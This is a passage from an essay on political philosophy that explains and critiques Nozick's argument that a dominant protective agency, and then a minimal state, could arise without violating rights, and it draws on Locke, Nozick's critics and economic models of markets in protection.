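# How a Dominant Protective Agency Can Arise Without Violating Anyone's Rights

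## Nozick's question and the rules of his argument

A dominant protective agency is a private firm, or a federation of firms, to which almost everyone in a territory belongs and which defends its clients' rights, judges their disputes, and punishes or exacts compensation on their behalf. The idea comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002). In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined people who have moral rights but no government and who can hire private protectors. He argued that they would end up under a single agency whose hold over the use of force makes it a small state, and that this could happen without anyone intending it or violating anyone's rights. The book won the National Book Award for Philosophy and Religion in 1975 and drew a large critical literature. Nozick never replied to his critics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert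 Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, so other people wrote most of the replies on his behalf.

The argument fills Part I of the book, and it starts from the question whether there should be any state at all (p. 4).

### The anarchist's charge

Nozick's opponent is the individualist anarchist, who accepts strong individual rights and holds that any state must violate them. The tradition runs from the nineteenth-century Americans Lysander Spooner and Benjamin Tucker to the economist Murray Rothbard, who had stirred Nozick's interest in the subject in a long conversation some years earlier (pp. xv, 335–336).

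One of the anarchist's two complaints concerns monopoly (pp. 51–52). A state punishes people who violate rights, so it concedes that punishing them can be legitimate. A robbery victim who catches the robber and punishes him fairly does what the state does. If the victim's act violates nobody's rights, then a state that punishes him for it violates his. To answer this complaint, a defender of the state has to name a right that the private punisher violates and the state's officers do not.

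The other complaint is that the state forces some people to pay for the protection of others. My neighbour does me no wrong if he declines to buy me a bodyguard, so a state that threatens to punish him unless he contributes to my protection does something to him that no private citizen may do.

Both complaints rest on the premise that a group of people acting as a state has no moral permissions beyond those its members already had. Somebody who thinks that a political community can acquire rights that no individual in it possesses will find the charge weak. Nozick grants the anarchist this premise, saying that what people may do to one another limits what they may do through a state or to set one up (p. 6). He lists three things that would justify the state: that it would be better than the best anarchy one could realistically hope for, that it would arise by a process involving "no morally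 impermissible steps", or that it would be an improvement if it arose (p. 5). Part I mostly pursues the second, which suits an opponent who says that a state necessarily violates rights, because one possible history without a violation refutes him. Such a history does not by itself show that a state that came about differently violated no rights.

The starting point of the history matters because a grim enough picture of life without government makes almost any government look attractive. A pessimist might compare the state with the war of all against all that Thomas Hobbes described. Nozick replies that a consistent pessimist would have to compare that war with the worst possible state, including future ones, and that the state of nature would then be the better option (p. 5). He also avoids the most optimistic assumptions, and starts from a society without government in which people generally,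 though not always, act as they morally should. This is the anarchist's own best realistic case, so if a state grows out of it, the anarchist cannot object that the description was biased against him.

### Locke's state of nature

Nozick takes the details of the state of nature from the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). In Locke's state of nature, people have moral rights but no government. They may act and use their possessions as they think fit, without asking anyone's permission, as long as they obey a "law of nature" that forbids harming another person's life, health, liberty or possessions (sects. 4, 6).

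Locke holds that everyone has the right to enforce this law. He reasons that a law nobody could enforce would be useless, and that among equals, whatever one person may do to enforce it, all may do (sect. 7). So anyone may punish an offender, whoever the victim was, but only in proportion to the offence, as far as reparation and restraint require (sect. 8). The victim alone also has a right to reparation for his loss, though others may help him collect it (sects. 10–11). On Locke's account, a hired protector may therefore punish offenders because anyone may, and may collect compensation because a client has asked for help.

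When everyone may judge, people give themselves the benefit of the doubt, overestimate the harm they have suffered, and punish too harshly out of anger. Excessive punishment violates rights, so the person punished has a grievance and may retaliate. Nozick explains why such feuds do not end (pp. 11–12). Suppose one party announces that he will stop. The other is secure only if he knows that the first no longer feels entitled to revenge, because someone who still feels entitled may try again when he gets a good opportunity. A single person's promise cannot give enough assurance of that. The problem remains even when both sides agree on the facts and the rights in question, and it gets worse when they disagree.

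A person may also have a valid claim against a stronger neighbour but no means of enforcing it. Locke says this makes the enjoyment of rights without government "very uncertain" (sect. 123), and that trying to punish offenders who can resist by force is often dangerous (sect. 126).

Locke concluded that civil government is the proper remedy, while warning that an absolute monarch is also a man who judges his own case, with a multitude at his command (sect. 13). Nozick thinks Locke reaches this conclusion too early. He argues that we must first consider everything people could do about these troubles by voluntary agreement, acting within their rights. Only then can we see how much trouble remains for a state to remedy, and whether the state would be worse than the trouble (p. 11). The main voluntary arrangement he has in mind is private protective agencies.

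Nozick adopts Locke's rights but not Locke's justification for them. Locke argues in the *Second Treatise* that people may not destroy one another because they are the workmanship and property of God (sect. 6). Nozick offers no precise theory of what rights rest on and calls the gap "yawning" (p. 9). Part I therefore argues conditionally that if people have roughly these rights, a state could arise without violating them.

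### Rights as limits on action

Someone who takes rights seriously might aim to minimize rights violations, giving graver ones more weight. Nozick calls this a "utilitarianism of rights" (p. 28). It keeps the structure of utilitarianism, which tells people to do whatever produces the most happiness overall, but replaces happiness with the non-violation of rights. Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of reducing violations of those same constraints.

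In Nozick's example, a mob enraged by a crime is about to kill and burn its way through part of a town, and someone could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. Under a utilitarianism of rights, he must punish the man if doing so lowers the weighted total of rights violations (pp. 28–29). The side-constraint view forbids this, whatever harm the mob then does.

The form that Nozick gives for a goal-directed agent with constraints is short: among the available acts that do not violate constraints C, choose the one that maximizes goal G (p. 29). Written out as procedures, with V(a) standing for the weighted total of rights violations that will occur if the agent does act a, the two views come to this:

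- Utilitarian of rights: from all available acts, choose the a that makes V(a) smallest.
- Constrained agent: strike out every available act that itself violates C, then from the remaining acts choose the a that makes G(a) largest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a case in which A can prevent W from murdering X, Y and Z only by killing B, who is innocent. Killing B is one violation and refraining leads to three, so a utilitarian of rights kills B. An agent bound by side constraints rules out killing B before he compares outcomes, so he refrains even if his goal is to reduce the number of murders.

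In a footnote (p. 29), Nozick considers whether the constrained agent could be described as a maximizer who attaches an infinite penalty to violating rights. The penalty would have to apply only to the agent's own violations, or else the agent would again kill one person to stop three killings. Nozick regards a goal that refers to "my" violations and gives them infinite weight as a gimmick, a side constraint rewritten as a goal.

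The form leaves G open. Nozick says he does not mean to imply that people are obliged to pursue any goals (p. 29), and for the same reason an agent may pursue whatever he likes inside the constraints, including profit, customers or influence in any quantity. C need not include any limit on the total power he ends up with. The rest of Part I is about whether an agent who never takes a forbidden step can still arrive at the position of a state.

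Constraints of this kind look irrational, because if violations are so bad, it seems better to commit one that would prevent several. Nozick defends the constraints by drawing on Immanuel Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means (pp. 30–33). A person may sensibly accept pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gets the benefit. But when someone sacrifices one person for others, the victim, who has only one life, gets nothing back, and there is no larger social being whose gain makes up for his loss.

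The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two weak points in Nozick's argument for side constraints. First, a utilitarian can hold that it is rational to reduce losses wherever they fall without believing in any social being. On this view, the visit to the dentist is just the special case in which all the losses fall on one person. Second, even if gains to some never outweigh losses to others, it does not follow that whoever imposes such a loss *wrongs* the person who bears it. Nozick does not clearly separate these two claims. Both points seem right, and they leave side constraints more asserted than proved. This matters little in his dispute with the anarchist, who asserts them too. A reader who does not accept these rights can still ask whether the anarchist's position leads to Nozick's.

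The constraints forbid aggression but allow people to use force against a threat, even an innocent one, such as a man whom somebody else has thrown down a well at you (p. 34). They do not oblige anyone to help, so I do not violate your rights by failing to provide what you need to protect them (p. 30). An agency that uses force every day would need answers to two questions that Nozick leaves open. One is whether it may injure innocent people whom an aggressor has strapped to the front of his tanks (p. 35). The other, which he hopes largely to avoid, is whether constraints give way when the alternative is a moral catastrophe (p. 30).

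### What an agency must do to be a state

To show that a state can arise in this way, Nozick needs a test for when a group of protectors has become a state. A common definition, in the tradition of the sociologist Max Weber, is that a state has a monopoly on the use of force in a territory. This definition fails if taken literally, because a territory can have a state even though groups like the Mafia and the Ku Klux Klan also use force there. Claiming a monopoly is not enough to make a group a state, since anyone can claim one (p. 23).

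Nozick settles for two necessary conditions for a state. The first is a monopoly on *deciding* who may use force and when. In his working version, the state announces that, so far as it can and allowing for cost, it will punish everyone it discovers to have used force without its express permission (p. 24). The second is that everyone in the territory, including those who pay nothing, gets the state's protection or at least is entitled to it (pp. 24–25).

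Private agencies appear to meet neither condition. They make no such announcement, and they would seem to act wrongly if they did, since people who join no agency have the same right to punish as anyone else. They are also businesses, which serve those who pay. The anarchist condemns the two features they lack, so Nozick has to show how an agency could acquire both without doing wrong. The monopoly he ends up claiming is looser than the one he began with. The agency asserts no special right over force, but it alone is in a position to enforce its judgments generally against everyone else's unreliable methods of punishing (pp. 113–115). Critics have reason to ask whether this monopoly still satisfies the first condition.

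Nozick places the ultraminimal state halfway between a market in protection and a full state (p. 26). It forbids all use of force by others except immediate self-defence, so nobody else may punish wrongdoers or collect compensation from them, but it protects only the people who buy its policies. The minimal state has the same monopoly, but it protects everyone in its territory against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing more. Nozick describes the minimal state as the ultraminimal state plus tax-funded vouchers for protection (pp. 26–27). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this language ill-chosen, because in the finished argument the minimal state levies no tax, and its paying clients cover the extra cost through the price of their own protection.

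A defender of the ultraminimal state holds that protecting rights is the state's only proper business, yet he would leave those who cannot pay without protection. This would be inconsistent if he were a utilitarian of rights. If he treats rights as side constraints, he can consistently hold that forcing one person to pay for another's protection violates a right, while leaving the other unprotected does not. Nozick adds that a consistent position may still be unacceptable, and that this one is consistent only if the monopoly does not itself violate rights (p. 30).

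Nozick argues that private agencies *will* give way to an ultraminimal state through an invisible-hand process, one that produces a pattern nobody aimed at, and that this will happen without violating anyone's rights. He then argues that the ultraminimal state *morally must* become a minimal state, because those who run the monopoly have a duty to protect the people they have stopped from protecting themselves (p. 52). The first claim is partly a prediction about how customers and firms behave, so facts about markets and violence can count against it. The second is about a duty that a real agency might fail to carry out, so Nozick relies on his starting assumption that people generally act as they ought.

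The whole argument then runs through five steps, each of which has to be free of rights violations:

1. People in a state of nature hire protective agencies (pp. 12–15).
2. One agency, or a federation of agencies, comes to serve almost everyone in the territory (pp. 15–17).
3. This dominant agency forbids the independents, the few who have joined no agency and enforce their own rights, to use methods on its clients that it judges unreliable or unfair (pp. 108–110).
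4. It compensates the independents for the disadvantage, most cheaply by protecting them against its own clients (pp. 110–113).
5. With the monopoly in place and protection extended to the independents, the agency is a minimal state (pp. 113–115).

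## How separate purchases of protection produce one dominant agency

Nozick takes the first two of these steps on pp. 12–17. He starts with neighbours who come when a victim calls for help and ends with one agency, or one federation of agencies, that almost everyone in the territory has joined.

### From helpful neighbours to hired protectors

Other people might help a victim because they are his friends, because they are public-spirited, because he has helped them before, because they want him to owe them help later, or for money (p. 12). A group can make this help more dependable by forming a mutual-protection association, in which every member promises to help any other member who calls.

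Nozick finds two inconveniences in such associations (pp. 12–13). All members are always on call, however little talent they have for the work. And any member can call out the rest simply by claiming that somebody has violated his rights. That leaves them at the disposal of quarrelsome and paranoid members, and of members who want help attacking an outsider and call it self-defence.

Division of labour removes the need for every member to be on call. The members pay some people to do the protecting, entrepreneurs go into the business, and firms begin to sell policies that offer more or less protection at different prices.

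Associations need rules for handling false or doubtful claims. The hardest case is a quarrel between two members of one association, each of whom demands help against the other. Nozick gives two reasons why an association that stayed out of such quarrels would not last. Its members would form factions, which might fight until the association broke up. It would also attract aggressors, since someone who had joined every association in the area could rob their members without fear that any association would act against him. So the associations that survive will have some procedure for deciding between members. Most people will prefer an association that tries to find out who is right to one that, for example, helps whoever complains first. Associations will want to look into quarrels with outsiders too, if only because it is expensive to fight every member's battles, just or unjust.

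A customer need not buy every protective service from one firm. He might hire only a neutral judge, and both sides in a dispute might agree on the same one (pp. 13–14). Nozick nevertheless expects the same agency to end up handling detection, arrest, judgment, punishment and the collection of compensation, for "obvious reasons" that he does not list. His remarks on existing courts suggest that the main reason is enforcement. People who dislike the state's courts can already take their disputes elsewhere, but if one party rejects the verdict, the other needs somebody who can enforce it.

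Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, doubts that such one-stop agencies would form. He thinks firms would sell specialised services and bundle them into packages, as they do now in private security and insurance. James Dale Davidson (1977), in *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines fifty or a thousand firms, some of which protect only long-haul truckers or only valuable gems. He asks whether a hardware shop would count as a protective agency if it promised to pursue anyone who picked the locks it sold. These are fair doubts about what the industry would look like, but they matter less for the next step, because even in a market full of specialists some firms would do the enforcing, and those firms could still clash.

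Agencies also have a commercial reason to discourage clients from taking revenge themselves. If a client punishes an outsider on his own, the outsider or his agency may strike back, and the client will want his agency to defend him in a fight it did not choose. Nozick expects agencies to refuse protection against counter-retaliation unless they had approved the original retaliation (p. 15), although he says an agency might instead charge much more to cover it. Rothbard, in Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, was not convinced that agencies would refuse.

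The refusal has its largest effect among clients of the same agency. A client who punishes a fellow client on his own loses his protection against the response, and the agency treats him as it would any outsider who used force on one of its clients. He keeps his right to punish but has good reason to stop using it. Nozick concludes that private enforcement among clients almost disappears.

### Three ways a clash between agencies can end

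At first several agencies will sell protection in the same area, and sooner or later clients of different agencies will fall out. If both agencies reach the same verdict there is little difficulty, though each might want to exact the penalty itself. The trouble comes when one agency sets out to punish a man whom the other believes innocent and has promised to protect. Nozick thinks that only three outcomes are worth considering (p. 16):

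- One agency wins. The two fight, and the same one wins every time. The loser's clients are badly protected against the winner's clients, so they move to the winner.
- The territory splits. Each agency wins the battles near its own base. People who live near one agency's base but subscribe to the other either move house or change agency, and the border becomes about as troubled as a border between states.
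- The agencies share a court. They fight often and about equally, or they realise that they would, and they agree to submit the cases on which they differ to some third judge. They might also agree on rules about which agency has jurisdiction over which cases.

In each case, Nozick says, almost everyone in an area comes under a common system that judges between competing claims and enforces rights. He thinks the result is "something very much resembling a minimal state", or several of them side by side.

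John T. Sanders, in *The Free Market Model Versus Government*, asks why there should be only these three. He imagines agencies A, B and C with clients spread evenly over the territory, where A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. He doubts that they would settle on a single set of rules, since A might make one deal with B and another with C. Nozick had already raised this case in an endnote (p. 336), where he leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show why it, too, leads to one agency or one federal structure.

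In one solution to the exercise, the agency that always wins in each pair has little reason to accept a court that might rule against it, so the separate deals that Sanders describes are the hardest to reach. A deal among all three is easier, because each agency gives up its victories over one rival in return for safety from the other, and all three save the cost of fighting. That makes a common court likely but not certain, and Sanders does not press the point. He allows that Nozick can answer the anarchist's moral objection by showing that a state *could* arise without violating rights.

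Davidson objects to the territorial split because nothing in Nozick's story fixes the borders. Clients near the edge can still change agencies. An agency from the other side could also buy a strip of land and open a branch, and nobody could forbid the sale without violating the owner's rights. Nozick answers that an agency's strength falls off with distance (p. 16). This explains a rough frontier but not a sharp one, and it gives an agency no moral reason to stop at the frontier.

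### Why customers leave the weaker agency

Most markets have room for several sellers, but Nozick argues that the market for protection does not, because the value of protection is relative (p. 17). A policy protects its holder against other people, so its value depends on how strong those people and their protectors are. Unlike sellers of other goods with relative value, protective agencies come into violent conflict as well as competing for customers, so a second-best policy loses value as more people buy the best one. As customers leave the weaker agency, it becomes weaker still, and more of them leave.

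Nozick gives a similar invisible-hand explanation of money, which he takes from the economist Ludwig von Mises (p. 18). In a barter economy, people accept goods they know others will accept, and this makes those goods even more widely accepted, until everybody uses one of them as money without ever having agreed to.

Nozick gives no figures, so the numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose each person has *d* disputes a year with people drawn at random from the territory. His agency settles a dispute with a fellow client at no extra cost, but a dispute with anyone else costs him *c*, because the agencies may fight over it. If his agency has a market share *s*, then a fraction (1 − *s*) of his disputes are with outsiders, and they cost him (1 − *s*)·*d*·*c* a year. The table sets *d* to 2 and compares *c* = $100 with *c* = $5.

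| Cost of an outside dispute | Market shares | Yearly cost to a client of the larger agency | Yearly cost to a client of the smaller agency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 60/40 | $80 | $120 | $40 |
| $100 | 70/30 | $60 | $140 | $80 |
| $5 | 60/40 | $4 | $6 | $2 |
| $5 | 70/30 | $3 | $7 | $4 |

At $100 per outside dispute and shares of 60/40, the smaller agency has to charge $40 less than its rival to keep its clients. If a quarter of them leave anyway, the shares become 70/30 and it has to charge $80 less. The gap is (2*s* − 1)·*d*·*c*, where *s* is the larger agency's share, so it grows with every client who moves to the larger agency. A client who stays with the smaller agency pays $20 more a year, although he has done nothing and nobody has violated his rights.

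So far both agencies fight equally well and differ only in size. If one of them usually wins, clients start moving to it even when the two have equal shares. Suppose an outside dispute costs a client of the stronger agency $50 and a client of the weaker one $150. At 50/50, those are also their yearly costs, so the weaker agency starts to lose clients at once.

The assumption that disputes arise at random also matters. Most people quarrel with those they live and trade among, so an agency's value to a client depends on its share of his neighbours and trading partners. An agency that serves a tenth of the people in the territory may still serve nearly everyone in one valley, which gives the others there a strong reason to join it. The territory therefore splits into areas with different dominant agencies.

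If the agencies agree on a shared court that lowers the cost of an outside dispute to $5, the gap at a 60/40 split is only $2 a year. The smaller agency can make that up with a slightly lower price or better service, so customers have little reason to concentrate in one firm. The strength of the pull toward a single dominant agency therefore depends on how costly it is when agencies disagree.

Agencies still have a reason to join the shared court. If an agency has 5 percent of the market, its clients pay $190 a year for disputes with the other 95 percent of people when the agency is outside the court, and $9.50 when it is inside. A small agency can do well, but it would struggle outside the court.

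### Whether honest agencies can fight without violating rights

Nozick says his story assumes that agencies try in good faith to stay within Locke's law of nature (p. 17). Honest agencies can still do wrong when they fight. Suppose Smith's agency finds that Jones robbed Smith, while Jones's agency finds that he did not. Smith's agency sends men to collect compensation, and Jones's agency drives them off. If Jones is guilty, his agency has used force to stop people from enforcing a valid claim. If he is innocent, Smith's agency has attacked an innocent man. Good faith may excuse the mistaken agency, but it does not undo the wrong to the other side. A long series of battles that ends with one agency winning would therefore almost certainly include violations of rights.

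Nozick later argues that a person may resist a method of judging him until he has information about its reliability (p. 102). That might clear Jones's agency of wrongdoing in some cases where Jones is guilty, but it does not clear an agency that punishes the innocent. Warren thinks an agency could become dominant without inherently violating anyone's rights, but he mentions that one might use Nozick's own views about procedural rights (claims not to be punished except by a reliable method) against Nozick here.

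The best reply comes from Nozick himself, who says that agencies may agree on a court "perhaps without fighting" once they see that they would otherwise fight continually (p. 16). A history in which they do this from the start contains no battles, and Nozick needs only one such history to answer the anarchist. But if agencies agree on a court before any fighting, customers lose most of their reason to gather in one firm. The history that best avoids violating rights ends with several agencies under a shared court, so Nozick's answer depends heavily on whether that arrangement counts as one dominant agency.

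### Whether agencies that share a court are one agency

Many critics say that a federation of agencies does not amount to one dominant agency. Eric Mack, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick and had made the objection himself in 1978, says that Nozick's phrase "one unified federal judicial system" obscures the fact that the agencies remain separate. They may compete on price and offer different packages to customers who want different things, and this may leave too much competition for the federation to qualify as a state. The libertarian writer Roy Childs made the same complaint in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (1977). According to Warren, Childs joked that one might as well say that all the world's farmers together have a monopoly on food. Davidson compares the agencies to telephone companies that serve the same area and connect their equipment so that customers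 of one can call customers of another. They still compete on rates, service and technology, and none can charge a monopoly price. The libertarian writer David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Nozick and the Minimal State*, thinks Nozick seems to have "defined a dominant agency into existence."

Nozick's account of the state requires a monopoly on *deciding* who may use force. These critics would be right if it required a monopoly on selling protection. Agencies with a common court have a body that decides, in the last resort, whether one client's protectors may use force on another client. Farmers have no common body that decides who may farm, and telephone companies do not rule on whether a call is permissible. A country with fifty police forces under one supreme court is still a state, even if the police forces compete for recruits and residents.

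This reply works only if the court has real authority. Two countries that send their disputes to an arbitration panel under a treaty also share a court, but they remain two states, partly because either can withdraw. In the illustration above, an agency with 5 percent of the market could not afford to leave the court. A bloc of agencies with half the market could leave at a much lower cost per client, because its members could still share a court. A federation that might break in two whenever a large bloc dislikes a ruling looks more like a treaty than a government.

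In Nozick's later steps, the dominant agency adopts a policy toward independents. Sanders also objects that agencies may have no common policy toward outsiders if they have agreed only on how to settle disputes among themselves, and that competition for position among them may make even that agreement unstable. The writer Julian Sanchez replies to Childs that a shared mechanism for settling disputes would let the agencies act as a cartel. It would certainly give them a place to meet and a threat to use against members who defy the others.

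The agencies might not need a cartel. Each already has a reason to defend its clients against methods of punishment it distrusts, so most independents would meet resistance from every agency without any central decision. But the resistance might be uneven. If one agency tolerated a method that the others forbade, nobody would be deciding which methods to allow across the whole territory. On balance, the reply to the federation objection succeeds if all agencies must use one court whose rules also cover the treatment of outsiders. It fails if the agencies only make separate agreements with one another, and Nozick gives no argument that they would prefer such a court.

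### Why anyone would stay outside

Gordon makes a second objection, which he has not seen elsewhere. He calls the movement of customers to the winning agency a "cascading" process and asks why it should stop before everybody has joined. If the cascade works, he argues, everyone becomes a client of one private agency. The society is then still a free-market anarchy, with no independents left for Nozick's later steps to apply to. If the cascade does not work, no dominant agency arises.

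Part of the answer is that the people who stay outside need not be those with the strongest incentive to join. In the illustration, an independent has no fellow clients, so all his disputes are with outsiders and cost him $200 a year. If an agency with nearly everyone in it charges $150, joining saves him about $50. He stays out if remaining the judge of his own case is worth more to him than that, and someone who expects fewer disputes than average may stay out too. Mack's encyclopedia entry mentions two other groups who may not join: anarchists who refuse on principle, and people who hope to benefit from the general suppression of crime without paying. The cascade therefore stops at a point set by the fee and people's tastes, not at an arbitrary one.

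Gordon says that a "substantial number" of people must remain outside, but it is hard to see why. Nozick claims only that *almost* everyone joins, and the question of whether an agency may forbid a person to enforce his own rights arises even if only one person stays out.

If there were no holdouts, the agency would have the consent of everyone it governed, and the anarchist could not identify anyone it had wronged. That result would be less interesting than the one Nozick wants. Warren notes that an institution to which everyone gives informed consent is easy to justify on principles that Nozick and the anarchists share. Justifying such a state refutes only the claim that no state could be justified under any circumstances. The libertarian anarchists of Nozick's time held the weaker view that a state is unjustified unless everyone whose rights it would otherwise violate has consented. To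 answer them, Nozick must show that a state can be justified even when at least one person has not consented.

### Whether the process would happen or only could

Some of these objections concern what would probably happen, and others concern what could happen. Warren accepts that one agency could come to dominate an area, but he thinks that stalemates and stable markets with several agencies are more likely. Rothbard thought that Nozick was trying to settle in advance, without looking at history, what a free market would do. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Mack reports Rothbard's related argument that if protection were close to a natural monopoly, at least some states should have arisen because customers freely subscribed to them, and none have.

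Nozick seems to have meant the stronger claim, since he later wrote in *Invisible-Hand Explanations* that a dominant agency "would arise by legitimate steps." Sanchez likewise reads the book's account as a prediction, and points to the tables in which Nozick later works out why rational clients would try to stop others from joining rival agencies. The prediction rests on assumptions about the cost of fighting and the difficulty of agreeing on a court, and Nozick supports these mainly by reasoning about incentives. Sanders and Warren both allow that the weaker claim, that such a history is possible, survives the objections so far.

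Gordon gives a reason not to rely only on the claim that no rights are violated. In his example, a man gets everyone on his block to hand over their property through high-pressure tactics that stop just short of violating rights. The absence of a violation would do little to recommend this arrangement. Gordon thinks Nozick also wants each step to be reasonable for the person who takes it. Switching agencies passes this test, since each client who moves in the illustration lowers his own costs. But the test is easier to pass when applied to one client at a time, because each departure leaves the remaining clients worse off.

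### Outlaw agencies

The argument so far assumes that agencies respect the law of nature. Nozick also considers an "outlaw" agency that does not (p. 17). Other agencies might unite against it, and people might refuse to deal with its clients, which would put them at a disadvantage. Nozick doubts that a boycott would be very effective, because people can hide which agency protects them, and an individual may accept a partial boycott to get the broader protection that an outlaw agency can sell.

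Nozick thinks an agency that openly robs and extorts, with no plausible claim to justice, would have a harder time than a state. Citizens who believe a state is legitimate pay its taxes and fight its wars partly because they think they should, and the victims of an open robber feel no such duty. He answers the question of what real counterweight there would be to such an agency by asking what counterweight there is to a state. This is a fair reply to a critic of anarchism who thinks only private protectors are dangerous, but it doesn't show that either danger is small.

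A more awkward case is an agency that presents itself as honest but always finds in favour of its own clients. Customers have a clear reason to join it, but the offer loses value as the agency grows, because it cannot take both sides when two of its clients have a dispute. A client of an agency with 10 percent of the market can expect its backing against an outsider in nine disputes out of ten, but at 90 percent the figure falls to one in ten. Other agencies can also refuse to let it use their court, which would raise its clients' costs sharply while it is small.

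Davidson adds that honest agencies would have a reason to spread their clients over a wide area, so that an outlaw agency in one place could not ruin them. If many did so, their territories would overlap, and a single agency would be less likely to dominate any one place than Nozick predicts.

Neither remedy helps much once the biased agency is the dominant one. Customers move to the largest agency because it wins battles and has many clients, so they would join an unjust winner as readily as a just one. By the time such an agency stopped pretending to be fair, it would have most of the customers and most of the force that the other agencies would need to unite against it.

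## Economic models of a market in protection

Nozick used informal reasoning about incentives to predict the outcome of a market in protection. Since the early 1990s, economists have built formal models of such markets, mostly to find out whether a society without government could remain without one. Their results bear on his claim that one agency, or one federation of agencies, would come to serve almost everyone.

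### Cooperation and collusion

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that agencies able to cooperate in settling disputes could also collude. He restated the argument in his *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* (1994), where he calls protection a network industry. Most firms can do without their competitors' goodwill. Cowen does not mind shopping at a supermarket that is in a price war with its rival, but he would mind hiring a protective agency whose decisions other agencies ignore. Agencies must therefore stay on friendly terms and reach one final decision when their clients' interests clash.

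Cartels usually break down because members cheat by cutting prices and new firms enter and undercut them. Cowen thinks a network of agencies could prevent both. A firm that the network expels or refuses to admit cannot promise its customers that disputes will be settled peacefully, so customers will avoid it even if it is cheaper. The network could then divide the market into exclusive territories and levy taxes.

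David Friedman, an economist who defends a society in which private firms supply law, replied to Cowen in *Law as a Private Good* (1994). According to Cowen, Friedman argued that the network would not need to attack firms that refused to cooperate, because they would have to settle their conflicts by violence, which is expensive, and would lose their customers. Friedman also expected a very large number of agencies, which would make a cartel hard to organise. He thought businessmen were less hungry for power than government officials.

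Cowen replied that an outlaw firm need not fight over everything. It could attract business by promising never to hand over its guilty customers, and ordinary competition would not stop it. He thinks such a firm would fail because the network would threaten it or cut off relations with it, and the same measures would work against a firm that broke a price agreement. He sees little difference in temperament between businessmen and officials, and he adds that the owners of a private network could keep the profits of a coup. He also notes that the United States has many police forces that still act together, so the relevant number is that of independent sources of final arbitration. He argues that if agencies are too numerous to collude, they are also too numerous to punish renegades.

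The point about final arbitration helps Nozick against critics who said a federation is not one agency. If Cowen is right, a hundred firms under one court of last resort can behave as a monopoly even though they bill separately. But his network, unlike the agency in Nozick's account, violates rights because it uses force to keep its position and taxes people who never agreed to pay.

Friedman's agencies may also violate rights, because they sell whatever law their customers will pay for. In *My Response to David Osterfeld*, Friedman says that the market tends to produce efficient law, which will be libertarian only if libertarians are right that efficient law and libertarian law largely coincide. He concludes that anarchy is not necessarily libertarian, but comes closer than a minimal state does.

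### Agreements that enforce themselves

Cowen treats punishing outlaws and punishing price-cutters as the same task. The economist Bryan Caplan (1993) distinguishes the two in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*. Each firm has its own reason to refuse to deal with a thief, because dealing with him is likely to get its employees hurt. Refusing to deal with a firm that charges low prices benefits the industry as a whole, but each firm that refuses loses a profitable trade. Caplan calls the first a self-interested boycott and the second an altruistic one. Caplan and Stringham (2003) developed this into a general distinction between self-enforcing and non-self-enforcing interaction in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*.

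Two small games show the difference. The payoffs are illustrative, and each cell lists agency A's payoff first. In the first game, the agencies choose whether to arbitrate their disputes or fight over them.

| | B arbitrates | B fights |
|---|---|---|
| **A arbitrates** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A fights** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B arbitrates, A gets 3 by arbitrating and 1 by fighting, so A has no reason to break the agreement and nobody has to police it. The only difficulty is getting started, because if A expects B to fight, A does better by fighting too. Economists call this a coordination game.

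In the second game, the agencies have agreed to charge a high price, and each decides whether to keep to the agreement.

| | B keeps the high price | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the high price** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A undercuts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A and B each do better by undercutting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 although both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a cartel that faces one needs some way of punishing members who undercut. Caplan and Stringham therefore argue that agencies could keep the peace without being able to fix prices.

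A network with enough power over its members could still punish them, so Caplan asks how much power a protection network would have. He contrasts credit card networks, which a bank must join to do business, with professional associations, whose members lose little by leaving. He thinks a protection network would be closer to a professional association. Most crime is local, so Los Angeles might have twenty firms that often deal with one another and rarely with firms in Boston. Because the facts differ from case to case, a central system would save little compared with two firms settling a case themselves. Agencies would also patrol streets and guard buildings, which they could keep doing if the network expelled them. Caplan describes these points as speculative.

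The argument about distance undermines Nozick's claim less than it undermines Cowen's larger fears, because Nozick needs one dominant agency in a territory, and a territory can be the size of Los Angeles. Cowen accepts that a market of many small agencies might produce small local monopolies, something like the Swiss confederacy, and he regards each as a government.

In another model, people obey judgments that nobody enforces. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast devised it to explain the law merchant, the private commercial law of medieval traders, and Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025) explains the rules. Before trading, a merchant can ask a judge whether the other merchant has any unpaid judgments. The two then trade, and either can cheat. A merchant who asked beforehand may appeal to the judge at some cost, and the judge rules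 against a cheat. Payment is voluntary, but the judge records every unpaid judgment, so the next merchant who asks will find out about it. This is enough to sustain the system over a wide range of conditions.

That is good evidence that private judgments can hold among people who want to keep trading, but weaker evidence about burglary. A burglar does not need his victim's future business, so a bad record hurts him less than it would a merchant. His agency does need to deal with other agencies, so the argument has to be about firms rather than individuals.

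The law-merchant model assumes that a judge exists. *Arbitration in Anarchy* (2020) models how neutral dispute resolution can arise without coercive force. It examines why a third party would want to provide the service, and why some disputants submit to arbitration and comply while others do not. Nozick does not address these questions when he describes equally matched agencies agreeing on a judge.

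### Keeping a new agency out

In *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* (2005), Cowen and Sutter defend what they had called the "paradox of cooperation" in *The Costs of Cooperation* (1999). This is the claim that whatever enables a society to cooperate for good ends also enables some of its members to cooperate for bad ones. They accept that a cartel takes more organisation than an arbitration scheme, but deny that arbitration is a simple coordination problem like choosing which side of the road to drive on.

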